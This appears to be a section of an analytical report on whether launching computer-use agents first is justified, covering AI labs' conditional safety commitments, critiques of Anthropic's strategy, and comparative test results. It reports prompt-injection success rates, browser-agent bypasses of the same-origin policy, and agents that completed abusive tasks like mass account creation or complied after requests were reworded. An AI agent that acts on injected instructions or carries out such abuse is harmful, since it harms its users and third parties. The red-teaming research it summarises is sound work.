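The possible damage was also on a different scale. A computer-use agent that makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction mostly hurts its own user. Someone who breaks into the computers of a hospital or power company can hurt thousands of people who never chose to use AI. It makes sense to give up more revenue for a few months' delay when the harm could be that severe.

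Finally, a developer can withhold a model more completely than it can withhold a product feature. Nobody outside the chosen group could use Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Anthropic had withheld computer use in 2024, programmers could still have taken the version of Claude on sale since June and connected it to free agent software such as Agent S.

Withholding a whole model also deprives customers of everything harmless it can do, so Anthropic needed a way to release most of Mythos without its hacking skills. Fable 5 does this by sending risky questions to a weaker model. Computer use would be much harder to divide this way, because the same ability to read web pages and act on them makes an agent both useful and vulnerable.

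## The "race to the top" and the 2026 dispute over it

Anthropic's safeguards for computer use seem to have had little influence on Google, OpenAI, Butterfly Effect or the open-source developers. Dario Amodei's case for the company relies on the broader influence of its policies and conduct over many years, which he calls the "race to the top". If Anthropic does influence other developers this way, the last premise of the "anyway" argument could be partly true even though nobody copied the October 2024 beta.

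### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026, a federal AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic leaked to the press, and the company faced a backlash. Constantin reported that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought Anthropic's response missed the main issue. Calvin posted a list of nine reasons he doubted Anthropic. Several were about speed, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and a comment by the company that "you can't do safety from second place".

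Amodei answered on 21 October, writing that "we can raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly. In the full text, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he added that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's points better, including the remark about second place.

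Constantin summarised Amodei as saying that the strategy only works at the frontier, but Amodei's own claim was weaker. If a good example only had an effect when it came from a leader, Anthropic could justify almost any launch that kept it in front. If the example merely has less effect from further back, the company can weigh some lost influence against the risks of a particular launch.

A company can also be at the frontier without releasing first, as Anthropic was while it held back Mythos. The best-known example Anthropic has set for other companies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the strongest model. Anthropic may not have wanted to lead then. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research would be relevant,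 but not at the very front, where it might speed up the race. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that people at Anthropic once thought they could set an example from slightly behind.

Amodei also listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer and cost Anthropic money. They are reasonable evidence that the company will make sacrifices, but they don't show that competitors followed, and rivals can take advantage of a sacrifice instead of matching it. In two cases some competitors did roughly the opposite. Amodei said rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. He also cited Anthropic's support for export controls, and Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI was dropping its support for them.

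### Which practices spread

The best evidence of imitation comes from safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will test for dangerous abilities and what protection each ability will require. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its policy. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, wrote that both companies had made "real and costly commitments", though he found neither document complete. The order and the short gap fit Amodei's account, but companies may also write such documents because governments and their own staff want them.

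OpenAI came closer to giving Anthropic credit when it revised the framework in April 2025. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that its adoption of two kinds of internal report, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". That is unusually direct for a competitor, though it doesn't say where OpenAI got the idea. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the capabilities report was also a new name for the scorecard OpenAI already produced, so OpenAI is more likely to have borrowed the safeguards report. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track, so companies without Anthropic's reputation for caution can evidently influence competitors too.

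The law has since given developers another reason to write these documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to the companies' voluntary frameworks. Anthropic may therefore have influenced its rivals indirectly, by giving legislators something to build on. Amodei also said that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Legislation may be the most important way the company has influenced its competitors. But this influence depends on legislators taking Anthropic seriously, so it supports the separate argument about revenue and standing at least as much as the argument for launching a product first.

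Bad examples could spread in the same way. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had been the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on models used only inside the company. OpenAI now has a second document too, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says it published to show how its practices fit the requirements in California and the EU. It also still uses its Preparedness Framework, which sometimes goes beyond the law. The laws are enough to explain both companies' decisions, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for OpenAI's. By the same standard, Anthropic shouldn't get credit for every good practice that a rival adopts a few months after it does.

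| Practice at Anthropic | What competitors did | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, September 2023 | OpenAI published one in December 2023 | Perhaps partly Anthropic's example |
| Reports on safeguards, October 2024 | OpenAI adopted them in April 2025 | Probably Anthropic's example, since OpenAI noted the parallel |
| Separate document for legal compliance | OpenAI published one later | New laws |
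| Restricted access to Mythos, April 2026 | OpenAI vetted users of its unrestricted models, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks | Unclear |
| Strict biological safeguards | Some sell against Anthropic on this point | Competition for customers |
| Support for export controls | OpenAI dropped its support | Unclear |

None of this did much to make computer-use agents safer. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that emails the wrong person or buys the wrong flight does far less harm than that. The race to the top could therefore improve safeguards against biological weapons without affecting whether a browser agent asks the user before it pays for something.

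### The "anyway" argument in Anthropic's policy

In the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Competitors' behaviour didn't change what counted as adequate. Version 2.0, which kept this approach, took effect on 15 October 2024, one week before Anthropic first launched computer use. At the launch, then, Anthropic's written policy on catastrophic risks gave it no general permission to accept more danger on the grounds that competitors were accepting it.

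Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed this on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to promote the second, more ambitious set of measures, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is what it calls a collective action problem, in which the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

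This is the "anyway" argument applied to pausing. It depends on replaceability, because a pause by Anthropic would achieve little if others did the same dangerous work in the meantime. It also includes the claim that a company that falls behind can't do useful safety research. That may be true of research that needs the newest models, but much less so of work on confirmation steps or prompt injection, which researchers can study on older models and freely available agents.

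The new policy allows Anthropic to use "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. If the industry-wide danger is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its public risk report has to:

- compare its models' abilities and protections with those of competitors, as far as it knows them;
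- explain how the comparison affected its judgment;
- describe any benefits of continuing;
- set out what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must both approve the risk report. Other risk reports need approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

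These requirements are useful because a company that justifies a release by saying competitors would do it anyway has to write down what it knows about those competitors, which Anthropic never did in public for computer use. But the requirements don't cover ordinary product risks, and the company makes the comparison itself.

Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

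1. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
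3. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could add at a similar cost or less, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. This promise covers models of any ability.

The first two promises leave a large gap between them. If three companies have equally capable models and one has poor safeguards, Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither promise to delay applies. People also make the "anyway" argument most often in this situation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

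### OpenAI's provision on rival releases

OpenAI had put a similar idea into its own policy ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers cases where another developer produces a system with dangerous abilities and doesn't protect it as well as OpenAI has promised to protect its own. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

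OpenAI may make this change only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

OpenAI's announcement described the trigger as a rival *releasing* a high-risk system, but its framework says "develop or release". A model that a competitor keeps for its own staff could therefore count. In normal reviews, OpenAI's safety advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to that judgment, so a competitor's release could influence a decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

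OpenAI needs good evidence about a competitor before it can loosen its normal safeguards. Anthropic keeps certain protections whatever its competitors do, but for the most capable models it has to meet the stricter industry-wide standard only if it has good evidence about competitors. When a company knows little about its competitors, as is usually the case, OpenAI's approach leads to more caution.

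### How standards could fall without anyone choosing it

Suppose two companies each start with safeguards that stop 90% of dangerous requests (the numbers here are invented). Each tries to stay one percentage point above the other, but neither can see the other's safeguards clearly, and each underestimates the other's rate by five points.

| Step | What the company believes about its rival | Its new level |
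|---|---|---|
| The first company adjusts | 85% | 86% |
| The second company adjusts | 81% | 82% |
| The first adjusts again | 77% | 78% |
| The second adjusts again | 73% | 74% |

After four steps, one company stops 78% of dangerous requests and the other stops 74%. Neither wanted this outcome, and at every step the company that lowered its safeguards believed it was still the more careful one.

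OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is a sensible defence against this error. But standards could fall even if everyone had accurate information. A new company might enter the market with safeguards that stop only half of dangerous requests, and every other company could then lower its own safeguards to just above that level.

Requiring that an adjustment not "meaningfully" increase overall risk would help, but the requirement applies to one adjustment at a time. If companies regard a 2% increase as too small to matter, ten such increases among them raise the total risk by about 22%. Glover's bandits likewise did a large harm in small steps, each taking a single bean from every plate. A limit on the total increase since a fixed date would be harder to get around.

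The companies reply that an unconditional promise can also make things worse. A developer that keeps its promise to stop while careless ones continue may protect nobody, like Glover's state that disarms alone. Anthropic's promises can also raise standards, since two of them require it to match better competitors or at least try to. If every company made a verifiable promise to be strict as long as the others were, they could all stay strict without any of them falling behind.

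That answer is good but incomplete, because companies that follow such rules can also all remain lax, each waiting for the others to improve. Whether they improve or stay lax depends on where they start and what they believe about one another, so conditional promises work much better when outsiders can check the facts. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

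Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he wrote in a personal capacity on the day the new version came out. He said that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, but that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei likewise defended the change, telling Calvin that the flexibility was necessary.

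If Karnofsky is right, the change looks less like a broken promise, but the original promise was also less useful. A commitment to pause can reassure rivals, and perhaps persuade them to slow down too, only if they believe the company will keep it under pressure. Rivals had less reason to be reassured if Anthropic was always likely to drop the promise once they declined to match it.

### Zarkesh on trusting only oneself to lead

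Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, the month of the first launch, to do research on computer use, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left the company around August 2026, partly because Zarkesh doubted whether the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that those doubts follow from a harmless-sounding belief among people at Anthropic that the company is more likely than its competitors to do good. This belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety and makes distrust of competitors useful. If OpenAI turned out to be nearly as responsible as Anthropic, much of the safety argument for racing OpenAI would disappear, and employees who are proud of their altruism would have to consider that their own work might have done harm.

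According to Zarkesh, Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should do research on making models more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The old forum comment about staying near the front fits the second stage. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. In the letter, Zarkesh doesn't discuss whether computer use put similar pressure on competitors in 2024, even though it was Zarkesh's first field at the company.

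The argument applies directly to a launch. Somebody who wants to be the first to release an agent needs to believe that rivals' versions will be worse, and has an incentive to believe it without checking. For Operator, that belief would have been wrong, or at best doubtful.

The best answer to Zarkesh is that a convenient belief can still be true. Most developers of agents publish no safety results, and Browser Use launched with no guardrails, so distrust of many competitors was reasonable. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next major training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Those actions are hard to explain if Anthropic cares only about staying ahead.

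This answer works better for rivals in general than for OpenAI, the rival that mattered most to Anthropic. In October 2024, OpenAI was Anthropic's nearest competitor in computer use and already had staff who thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. Zarkesh proposes more trust between companies as the remedy. The letter's main example is OpenAI's publication in November 2026 of figures on how well its unfinished models predict text. Developers normally guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh grants that OpenAI may also expect to benefit if the figures become the basis for an agreement on slowing down.

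### The LessWrong critique

Three days after Zarkesh's letter, a writer called CA23 posted a long critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. CA23 describes the company's real plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. CA23 calls this plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be short, perhaps less than a month.

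CA23 opposes the strategy but lists several points in Anthropic's favour, including that the company "has probably counterfactually improved some of the safety practices of its competitors". The last premise of the "anyway" argument depends on this kind of claim about what rivals would have done without Anthropic.

But an improvement in *some* practices has to be large enough to make up for any acceleration. In the simple model, going first breaks even if it cuts rivals' harm by 11%. If the launch also leads rivals to release three months earlier, the required cut rises to about 16%. Better reports on biological risk wouldn't count towards that cut when the product is a browser agent.

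CA23's doubt about the lead also weakens Anthropic's first promise about competitors, because a promise to delay while ahead means little if the company is only ever a few weeks ahead. Anthropic's defenders can point to Mythos, which the company kept holding back after OpenAI had caught up. They can also say that a short lead is still better than leaving the frontier to less careful companies, and CA23 accepts that Anthropic's plan is one of very few that anyone has fully laid out. Neither reply does much to justify launching products early. A company that intends to use its lead to work on safety should avoid anything that helps competitors catch up, and a public release lets them study what it has built.

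### Soares on the duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that the choice is difficult. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026), he writes that leaders of AI companies excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether that makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone's life, but he is confident that anyone who does so also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

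The Center for AI Safety complained more bluntly in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published the day before, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Soares' version is harder to dismiss because it applies even if the "anyway" argument is sound. A company that says it must act because its rivals will act is relying on a fact that it would prefer to be false. If it makes no effort to change that fact, it is reasonable to question how strong that preference is.

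Anthropic can reply that it has tried. It worked on SB 53, and in June 2026 it urged its rivals and partners to help build an international system for controlling advanced AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei has since written an essay calling for developers to slow progress at the frontier. Anthropic's policy also includes a small version of Soares' duty. Whenever the company justifies a high-risk decision by comparing itself with competitors, it has to report its efforts to encourage regulation, though those efforts needn't have achieved anything.

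The leaked bill shows why critics weren't satisfied. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so offering such a weak starting point as late as September was a very bad sign. The draft would also have overridden a good deal of state law.

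For computer-use agents, changing the circumstances would have taken much less work than negotiating an international treaty. Before October 2024, Anthropic could have proposed a few common rules to OpenAI and Google, such as requiring confirmation before every purchase and publishing failure rates for prompt injection, though there is no public sign that it tried. All three companies later adopted confirmations in their consumer products, so they might have agreed on at least that rule without much difficulty.

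## What the cases show together: timing, safeguards and disclosure

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Butterfly Effect all adopted some kind of confirmation step. They may have copied one another, or each may have found the same obvious answer to a shared problem. Comparing the rivals, with Browser Use representing the open-source projects, helps to show which explanation is right.

| | Project Mariner | Operator | Manus | Browser Use |
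|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did work begin before October 2024? | Almost certainly | Yes, probably by 2023 | No sign of it | No, but similar free agents existed |
| Days from the first launch to release | 50, to trusted testers | 93 | 135, by invitation | 15 |
| Main safeguards | Works only in the active tab; asks before purchases | Confirmations, watch mode, blocked sites and a monitor for prompt injection | Separate cloud machine; confirmation or takeover, described seven months later | None found; developers recommended a sandbox |
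| Safety document | None found | System card with failure rates | None found at launch | None found |
| Dependence on Anthropic's model | None | None | Heavy at launch | Optional |

The number of days is very weak evidence of when a company started work. Browser Use came out first, although its founders started after Google and OpenAI.

The table also leaves out any developer that dropped its own agent because of the first launch, or decided to wait because of the early attacks on Claude, since that developer released nothing to compare. All four rivals were responding, if they responded at all, to the same launch, so nobody can observe what would have happened in the winter of 2024 without it.

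### How the AI Agent Index chose and coded its agents

Operator is the only one of the four that came with a detailed safety document. To find out how typical that is, it helps to have a larger sample, and the best one comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used language models to search for candidates, which produced 95, and then picked 30 according to three sets of criteria:

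- **Agency.** The agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three actions of its own choosing, make changes on a computer and handle varied tasks.
- **Importance.** It needed at least one sign of significance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth $1 billion.
- **Practicality.** It had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills.

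The last requirement would have excluded Anthropic's October 2024 beta, which only developers could use. The index therefore covers the products that came afterwards.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent to keep the standards consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They had to settle disagreements over 37 entries. They used only public information and did not test the agents. Companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

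Eight of the fields concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields. Only four systems had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, while Manus tied for the fewest, with one.

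Browser agents were among the most autonomous. The researchers graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, with few chances for the user to step in during a task. Business agents could also reach level 5 once a company had set them running.

The browser group has only five members, though, and the boundaries between groups are a little odd. The browser group includes agents that operate phones, while ChatGPT agent counts as a chat product and the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use under business agents. So the finding about autonomy is useful as a general description, but small differences between the groups don't support strong conclusions. Safety information was missing for 60% of the entries on browser agents, 66% of those on business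 agents and 44% of those on chat agents.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition covering agents available in 2024, found the same broad pattern, with plenty of information about what agents could do and little about how developers managed the risks. That edition had looser entry rules and included more academic projects, and according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only nine fields carried over unchanged. The two editions therefore can't show whether disclosure got better or worse. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and it describes agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

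### Disclosure is not safety

Anthropic published no failure rates for prompt injection with its 2024 beta, and OpenAI published several for Operator three months later. By May 2026, Anthropic was disclosing more than OpenAI. VentureBeat compared that spring's safety documents and found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 against prompt injection in four settings, including browsers and general computer use. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering attacks it already knew about in one setting, and Google published none.

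Anthropic's most alarming figure was a 31.5% success rate for attacks on its browser agent with the safeguards switched off. With safeguards on, the rate was 0.5%. A buyer who saw only the first figure might conclude that Claude was the riskiest choice, but the other companies had published nothing comparable. The lower figure applies only to Anthropic's own products. Developers who buy the model through the API don't get the same safeguards, much as in October 2024.

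A company can also disclose a lot and still sell an agent that does what it shouldn't. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports a test of five agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, such as opening multiple accounts and impersonating a customer. Some scenarios didn't apply to every agent.

| Agent, October 2025 | Abusive tasks completed | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
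| Claude computer use | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Manus | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14 of 16 | 0 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 16 of 19 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 15 of 18 | 2 |

Some of the agents refused at first but complied when the testers reworded the request. hCaptcha sells software that detects agents like these, so it has an interest in alarming website owners, and the test was small. Still, Anthropic had told the public far more about its agents than Butterfly Effect had, but the two companies' agents did equally badly on this test. Part of the reason may be that Manus was still running partly on Claude.

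The result counts against the view that Anthropic has the safer agent. Before the first launch, Anthropic had named mass account creation as a likely form of abuse. A year later, hCaptcha's testers saw no sign that Anthropic's safeguards stopped such requests. But a short test wouldn't show whether Anthropic would have noticed and banned a customer who kept making them.

### How often attacks succeed

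Anthropic does much better on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest comparison, based on a public competition with prizes. Some 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to act against their users, without knowing which model they were attacking. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

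Every model failed some of the time. Overall success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In scenarios that involved operating a screen, the rates for those two models were 1.1% and 16.2%, and the average across models was 3.1%.

These rates don't translate directly into danger for users. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which usually isn't true of a real attacker. The competition also tested models rather than finished products, so a monitor or a confirmation step might have stopped some of the successful attacks. But an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day gives attackers many chances.

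Prompt injections succeed much more often when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported on another test, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rivals did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

Anthropic's lead in resisting prompt injection doesn't seem to have shrunk, as one might expect if competitors had been learning from its example. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) quotes figures that appear to come from Anthropic. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ too much to measure how the gap has changed, but Anthropic was ahead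 in each.

The gap nearly disappears with simpler attacks. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) hand-wrote attacks based on published descriptions and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 during multi-step browser tasks. No attack succeeded in 140 valid trials, so the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 2.6%. But in coding tasks, hand-written attacks on the same two models had average success rates of 33% for Claude and 67% for GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that both companies had trained their models hardest against browser attacks because researchers had tried so many of them.

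Better models can't fix every weakness in the browser around them. In April 2026, University of Washington researchers presented a study of how seven browsers with built-in agents affected the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data. Four gave attackers ways around it: ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. The researchers carried out a working attack on Atlas and found conditions for similar attacks in the other three.

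Chrome's presence on that list is a little surprising, since Google had published a detailed plan for limiting its agent to relevant sites. The researchers may have tested it before all of those protections were in place. The least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, was also the least capable, and browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. A developer's product can therefore be safer partly because it does less, and it may then not win many users from a riskier one.

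### Copying, a shared problem or the law

Similar safeguards could have at least three causes, and each would leave a somewhat different trace.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals copied Anthropic | Anthropic's safeguards come first, and rivals reproduce their particular details | Google and OpenAI had confirmations before Anthropic sold a consumer agent |
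| Everyone faced the same problem | Precautions cluster at the same risky moments, but the designs differ | Companies ask before payments, but Google also limited tabs, OpenAI added a monitor and Manus used a cloud machine |
| The law required it | Safeguards arrive around legal deadlines, and documents improve more than products | Confirmations came before the new AI laws took effect, while safety frameworks are now partly a legal duty |

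A shared problem best explains why developers' safeguards are similar. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the agents in the index ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. This suggests that nearly all of these models share a weakness in how they follow instructions, which would naturally lead their developers to similar defences.

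Copying may still explain a few details, but in the clearest candidates Anthropic would have been copying OpenAI, the reverse of what would support the "anyway" argument. Anthropic added confirmations to its Chrome extension after Operator had them, and it published detailed failure rates after OpenAI did. There is no evidence that OpenAI's example prompted either decision.

Differences between companies are also evidence against the idea that they copy each other's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up well, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse. The test wasn't about computer-use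 agents, but it shows that safeguards can still differ widely when every company can see that better ones are possible.

The new AI laws can't explain the confirmation steps in Mariner and Operator. Ordinary consumer law might have played a part, since a company that spends a customer's money without asking can expect complaints. Outside requirements have had a clearer effect on paperwork. Only five agents in the index had no documented compliance with a security or privacy standard, while 25 had no internal safety results. Business customers often insist on compliance certificates, but few have been asking for prompt injection rates.

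Since late 2025, a fourth possibility has been that companies learn from the same tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan has run the competition repeatedly with Britain's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After the first one, the organisers gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models. This probably helps a rival's defences more than a look at Anthropic's product would, whichever company launched first. A company has to supply a model for people to attack, but it can do that without selling the model to the public.

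### What a short gap between launches can show

Three of the four rivals released something within 100 days of the first launch. That looks like a reaction, but a short calculation shows why it needn't be. Suppose five developers are each working on an agent, know nothing of one another, and are equally likely to finish on any day of the following year. The chance that at least one of them releases within 93 days is

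1 − (1 − 93/365)⁵ ≈ 0.77

A gap as short as the one before Operator's release would be quite likely even if the earlier release had no influence on it. With only two developers and a two-year period, the chance of such a gap falls to about 24%, so it would be stronger evidence of influence. Nobody outside the companies knew how many agents were nearly ready in October 2024, so the gap can't show whether one release influenced the other.

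The companies' own plans are better evidence. Mariner's release date followed those plans and Operator's mostly did, as expected if the companies were working in parallel. If Anthropic's launch had sped them up, there would probably be unfinished products or former employees who remember a rush, but no such evidence has emerged.

The cluster of launches could also have had a common cause. Around 2024, models became good enough at reading screens and following long instructions for agents to be worth selling, which gave many companies a reason to launch at about the same time. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 agents they studied were released or gained major new abilities in 2024 or 2025. Many of these were business products with little connection to Anthropic's beta.

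None of this rules out a general race. Franziska Roesner, a senior researcher on the University of Washington study, said companies were releasing agent browsers because of competitive pressure. She is probably right, but by 2026 that pressure came from half a dozen companies, and it is hard to say how much of it started with a beta for developers.

### How Cottier estimated the effect of GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) comes closest to measuring one release's effect on rivals, though it concerns an older model. It traces how OpenAI's language model GPT-3 spread through the industry, using case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, with dates, costs and team sizes for each. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model seven months later, and Meta released an openly available equivalent after 23 months.

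Those intervals don't show when the rivals would have got there anyway. Cottier therefore tried to work out when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI hadn't built it. He made three estimates and combined them:

1. He extended the trend in the computing power used for training. An average model would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months later than GPT-3 did. He gave this estimate a weight of 30%.
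2. He repeated the exercise but allowed for the fact that leading models often use about ten times as much computing power as the trend. That put the expected date only two months after the real one. He gave this 50%.
3. He asked a researcher who had trained large models, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other companies in this direction about a year early. He gave this 20%.

The weighted average is about 11 months, with a 90% range of 5 to 17. Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its findings, it would have taken about six months, with a range of 1 to 18, for anyone else to discover either a model as good as GPT-3 or the principles behind it. These are informed guesses, and the first and second estimates use the same data. But they are guesses about the right quantity, which is the acceleration, and their wide ranges reflect how little anyone can know from outside.

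Cottier thought publicity about what GPT-3 could do had sped up rivals more than any other factor, including donated computing power and free software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and the money, but they held back because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be. By October 2024, Google and OpenAI were already convinced that computer-use agents were worth building, so they had much less to learn from Anthropic's beta. That is a reason to expect less acceleration from the first launch, though smaller developers might have learned more from it.

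Cottier also anticipated the dispute over the "anyway" argument. A developer might want to publish first to set a better example of how to release a model responsibly. Rethink Priorities warned that developers should look harder at whether they are really in a race to publish, since the harm from speeding up the field could outweigh that benefit. Cottier found it plausible that OpenAI had published earlier than it needed to in order to be first, but he didn't have enough evidence to be confident.

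Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for computer-use agents. A researcher could attempt one by using OSWorld scores in place of computing power and estimating when the trend would have reached Claude's 14.9% without Anthropic. But there were only a few months of scores before the first launch, which is very little data for a trend. The method would also estimate only when a rival could have built a product, while OpenAI's launch date depended partly on how much risk its leaders would accept. It would be much better to compare the release plans that Google and OpenAI had on 21 October 2024, the day before Anthropic's launch, with the plans they had a month later.
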